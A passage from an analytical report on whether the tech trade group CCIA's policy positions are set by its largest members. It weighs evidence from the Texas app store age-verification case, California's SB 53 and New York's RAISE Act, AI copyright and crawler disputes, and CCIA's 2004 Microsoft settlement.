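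CCIA's positions match its largest members' interests well. Those members may set the positions, and the large share of CCIA's money that comes from contributions beyond dues makes this more plausible, but the match could also have other causes.

Companies may join and fund CCIA because they already agree with it. CCIA's staff may sincerely believe that regulation slows innovation, in which case Google's money helps them promote that view but doesn't change it. The January letter gives some support to this, because dozens of free-market groups signed it and many of them would probably oppose state AI laws whoever funded them, although some may also take money from technology companies.

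The positions could also come from ordinary agreement among members. Members that deploy AI gain from broad preemption and cheap cloud services, so a vote with one ballot per member might well have produced the same requests. Google and Amazon also sell so many things that nearly any position against regulation will help some part of their business. A match between CCIA's positions and what the two companies sell is weak evidence of their influence, since it would appear without that influence too.

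CCIA's opposition to chip tariffs is weak evidence of who sets its priorities, because almost every member benefits from that position. If it endorsed the original FRONTIER Act, which offered most members little, that would be better evidence that frontier developers set them. Minutes showing that a large contributor changed a draft position would be stronger evidence still. Without such records, the most useful cases are those in which a large member and other members want different things.

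## What happens when members or AI developers disagree

If two members want opposite things, CCIA has to back one, stay silent or find wording both can accept. Its choice is better evidence of who has influence than a position that benefits every member.

In August 2026, CCIA asked New York's governor to veto a bill on warnings for generative AI and said it represented "a broad cross-section of communications and technology firms" (CCIA, 2026). Its members do range from chipmakers to a ticket reseller, but a few companies can still decide what a broad association asks for.

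### Research on other trade associations

*One Voice, But Whose Voice* (2013), by the management scholar Michael Barnett, compares the activity of 148 major trade associations over time with the profits of the industries they represent. Barnett found that associations spent more when the profits of their industry's four largest firms fell, but that the profitability of the industry as a whole made no difference. He takes this to mean that large firms exert control over what associations do.

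That is suggestive, but it is evidence about spending rather than positions. Large firms may give more when they are in trouble without overruling anyone. CCIA's income loosely fits Barnett's pattern. It soared in 2022 when four very large companies were under threat, although the trigger was a bill rather than a fall in profits.

*US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024) offers a different explanation, drawn from climate policy. Its sources blamed the "lowest common denominator" mentality of industry groups on influential fossil fuel members, for whom climate policy could be a matter of survival. On this account, the member with the most to lose gets its way, even if it isn't the biggest. Companies that publicly favor stronger climate policy often stay in these associations anyway, so continued membership is poor evidence that a company agrees with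 its association's positions.

### Age checks in app stores

The clearest split among CCIA's members is over age checks and parental consent, which have little to do with AI. CCIA is fighting a Texas law on these requirements, SB 2420, in court. The law puts much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the two main phone app stores. Both companies have publicly criticized such laws, largely on privacy grounds.

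Meta wants laws that require app stores to verify users' ages. Its lobbying helped this model spread, and Snap and X also support it, according to *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*, a news report on the Texas case. Meta benefits because Instagram has less checking to do if Apple and Google have to verify ages. X was a CCIA member in 2024, so at least two companies on that year's member list, Meta and X, disagreed with Apple and Google about these laws.

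CCIA sued in October 2025, and Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted his order in June 2026. On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to step in, in an unsigned order that gave no explanation, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). Texas can therefore enforce the law while the case continues, as CCIA acknowledged in *Supreme Court Opts not to Intervene and Block a Texas App Store* (2026).

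On August 4 the Fifth Circuit heard arguments on whether Pitman had ruled correctly. The judges discussed whether an app store deserves the free-speech protection of a bookstore or only that of a shopping mall, and seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, according to *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled since.

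CCIA took the side of Apple and Google against Meta, which is very likely still a member, although it could have stayed out of this dispute. So even a very large member can't always veto a position, and CCIA doesn't always limit itself to positions all its members can accept.

The reason Apple and Google prevailed is less clear. They had the most to lose, and each has an employee on CCIA's board, while no board member is identified as a Meta employee. But most CCIA members may also have supported them. The law requires app developers to give their products age ratings, and CCIA (2026) told the Supreme Court about its "app store and developer members", not just the stores. Uber, eBay and Pinterest all make apps. If each member had one vote, the result could well have been the same, which would roughly fit CCIA's "cross-section" claim.

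CCIA may also have acted on principle. CCIA (2026) argues that the law restricts lawful speech and compares it to demanding ID at a bookstore or library. It has also made free-speech arguments against age rules that Meta dislikes. CCIA and NetChoice are fighting another Texas law, on minors' use of online services, that covers Facebook and Instagram. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) agreed to rehear that case before all its active judges and threw out a July ruling by a smaller panel. Meta may put up with CCIA's stance on app stores because CCIA helps it fight other laws.

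### Frontier safety laws in California and New York

Frontier developers disagreed openly over California's SB 53. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

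By September 2025, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. CCIA still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further, and said so in a joint letter with TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reproduces much of that letter alongside Anthropic's letter of support.

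| Company | CCIA member? | Public position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in 2024 | Supported it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Not in 2024 | Did not endorse it; welcomed it once signed |
| Meta | Very likely | Called it "a positive step" once signed |
| Google | Yes | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic argued that the bill would write into law practices Anthropic already followed, and that without the bill companies might cut back on safety work to compete. This argument is partly self-interested, since the bill would hold Anthropic's rivals to rules that would burden Anthropic little. OpenAI was more guarded. In August 2025 it asked California to let companies meet any state requirements partly through the EU's code of practice and their testing agreements with the US government (OpenAI, 2025). After the governor signed the bill, OpenAI praised it as a path toward "harmonization with the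 federal government", according to Fortune (2025).

CCIA's main objection was that the bill should target risky models, whatever the size of the company behind them. The joint letter gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. The expert group that California's governor had set up also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Dropping them would also have benefited the largest developers, because their smaller rivals would have faced the same duties. The letter also asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty, and for a clear statement that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have substantially modified. That last request matters most to companies that let anyone download and adapt their models, as Meta did with Llama.

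CCIA's letter may therefore have been close to what Meta wanted. Meta did praise the final law, but by then the governor had signed it and Meta had little to gain from complaining. CCIA continued to criticize the law's focus on large developers.

Google's silence is even harder to interpret. It registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 but took a public position on only one, which concerned online age checks, according to The Markup (2025). The Markup reported that Google instead pays groups to influence legislators on its behalf, including the California Chamber of Commerce, which signed the SB 53 letter with CCIA. Google may have been happy to let others object for it. Or it may not have cared much either way, because Anthropic's letter listed Google DeepMind among the labs that already had similar safety practices, so the bill would probably have required Google to change little.

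CCIA took a harder line on New York's RAISE Act, which had similar aims but fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CCIA (2025) asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it in June 2025, arguing that the act would make developers liable for uses they couldn't control, especially with publicly shared models. It also signed a joint letter against the bill, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The other signatories included the Business Software Alliance and Engine, which represents startups, so opposition wasn't confined to the largest companies' allies. The four developers' views of the bill at the time are unconfirmed, so RAISE is a less useful test than SB 53.

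SB 53 shows that CCIA doesn't speak for frontier developers as a group. The gap between them may have widened since. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member in 2024, so CCIA had no duty to follow them. SB 53 is much weaker evidence of how CCIA chooses between its own members, because no member is known to have supported the bill before it passed.

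CCIA helps Anthropic when its own members have the same interest. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, CCIA and three other trade associations filed briefs with courts in California and Washington. Schruers said the case mattered to "anyone doing business with the U.S. government", which includes Amazon and Google.

### Copyright and AI crawlers

CCIA has argued for years that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, meaning that US law allows it without the owner's permission. In comments to the US Copyright Office, CCIA (2023) called its members "leaders in AI innovation" and said they therefore had a significant interest in copyright law that promotes AI. When the Copyright Office reported in 2025 that training can be fair use, CCIA welcomed this but objected to several of the report's other conclusions.

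In April 2026 CCIA (2026) made the same argument to a federal court in northern California, in a dispute over song lyrics. It said that training uses lyrics to find patterns and build new tools, and that copyright isn't meant to protect existing businesses from competition. The developer in that case is very likely Anthropic, which music publishers have sued there over lyrics. A ruling that training is fair use would help Google, Meta and Amazon just as much. CCIA's 2024 member list includes no record label, film studio or news publisher that would want the opposite ruling.

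Cloudflare is the member most likely to disagree. It sells tools that let websites block or charge AI crawlers, which collect web pages for AI companies. Google has the opposite interest, because it needs access to as much of the web as possible for its search engine and AI models.

In *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026), CCIA opposes any law that would narrow fair use or impose "de facto licensing requirements", but it accepts voluntary commercial agreements. This position lets Google keep its right to train without a license and lets Cloudflare continue helping websites sell access. Both are possible because fair use doesn't oblige a website to let a crawler in. Cloudflare might do better under broad fair use, since a publisher that can't rely on copyright has more reason to pay for blocking.

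No confirmed evidence shows that Cloudflare objected to CCIA's position, or that CCIA drafted the passage with Cloudflare in mind. AI developers also commonly support voluntary deals. CCIA's wording therefore avoids a possible conflict between members but doesn't show that one prevailed over another. A law requiring AI companies to follow websites' instructions to crawlers would be a better test, because Google and Cloudflare would probably want different things from it. CCIA's position on such a law is unconfirmed.

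### The 2004 Microsoft settlement

The best-documented case of a payment accompanying a change in CCIA's position dates from 2004. CCIA had fought Microsoft for years, and in 2001 its president, Ed Black, called the company's behavior "consistently, constantly illegal". The two sides settled in November 2004, and Microsoft (2004) announced the deal but kept the financial terms confidential. According to The Register (2004), the Financial Times then obtained documents showing that Microsoft had paid $19.75 million, of which $9.75 million went to Black personally. Black also got a three-year contract with a salary of $500,000.

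In return, CCIA gave up three legal actions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It dropped its appeal to the Supreme Court over the US government's settlement with Microsoft, stopped supporting the European Commission in Microsoft's appeal against an antitrust decision, and withdrew its own complaint to the Commission about Windows XP. Microsoft joined the association as part of the deal.

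BetaNews' *Microsoft Critic Nets $9.75m in Settlement* (2004) named Sun Microsystems, Yahoo and Oracle as the board members that approved Black's bonus. But Nokia, which also had a board seat, left CCIA. Its spokeswoman said the "settlement content and process were inappropriate", according to IT World Canada.

The episode shows that a single company's money could come with a complete change in what CCIA did, and that an objecting member could do little except leave. The payment doesn't prove that Microsoft simply bought CCIA's position, because settlements normally trade money for dropped claims and other opponents were giving up too. Microsoft settled with the software company Novell on the same day for more than $500 million.

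This episode is weak evidence about AI, however. The money came from an opponent ending a legal fight, not a member funding a campaign. Most of the companies involved have no connection to CCIA today, and Microsoft had left by 2021.
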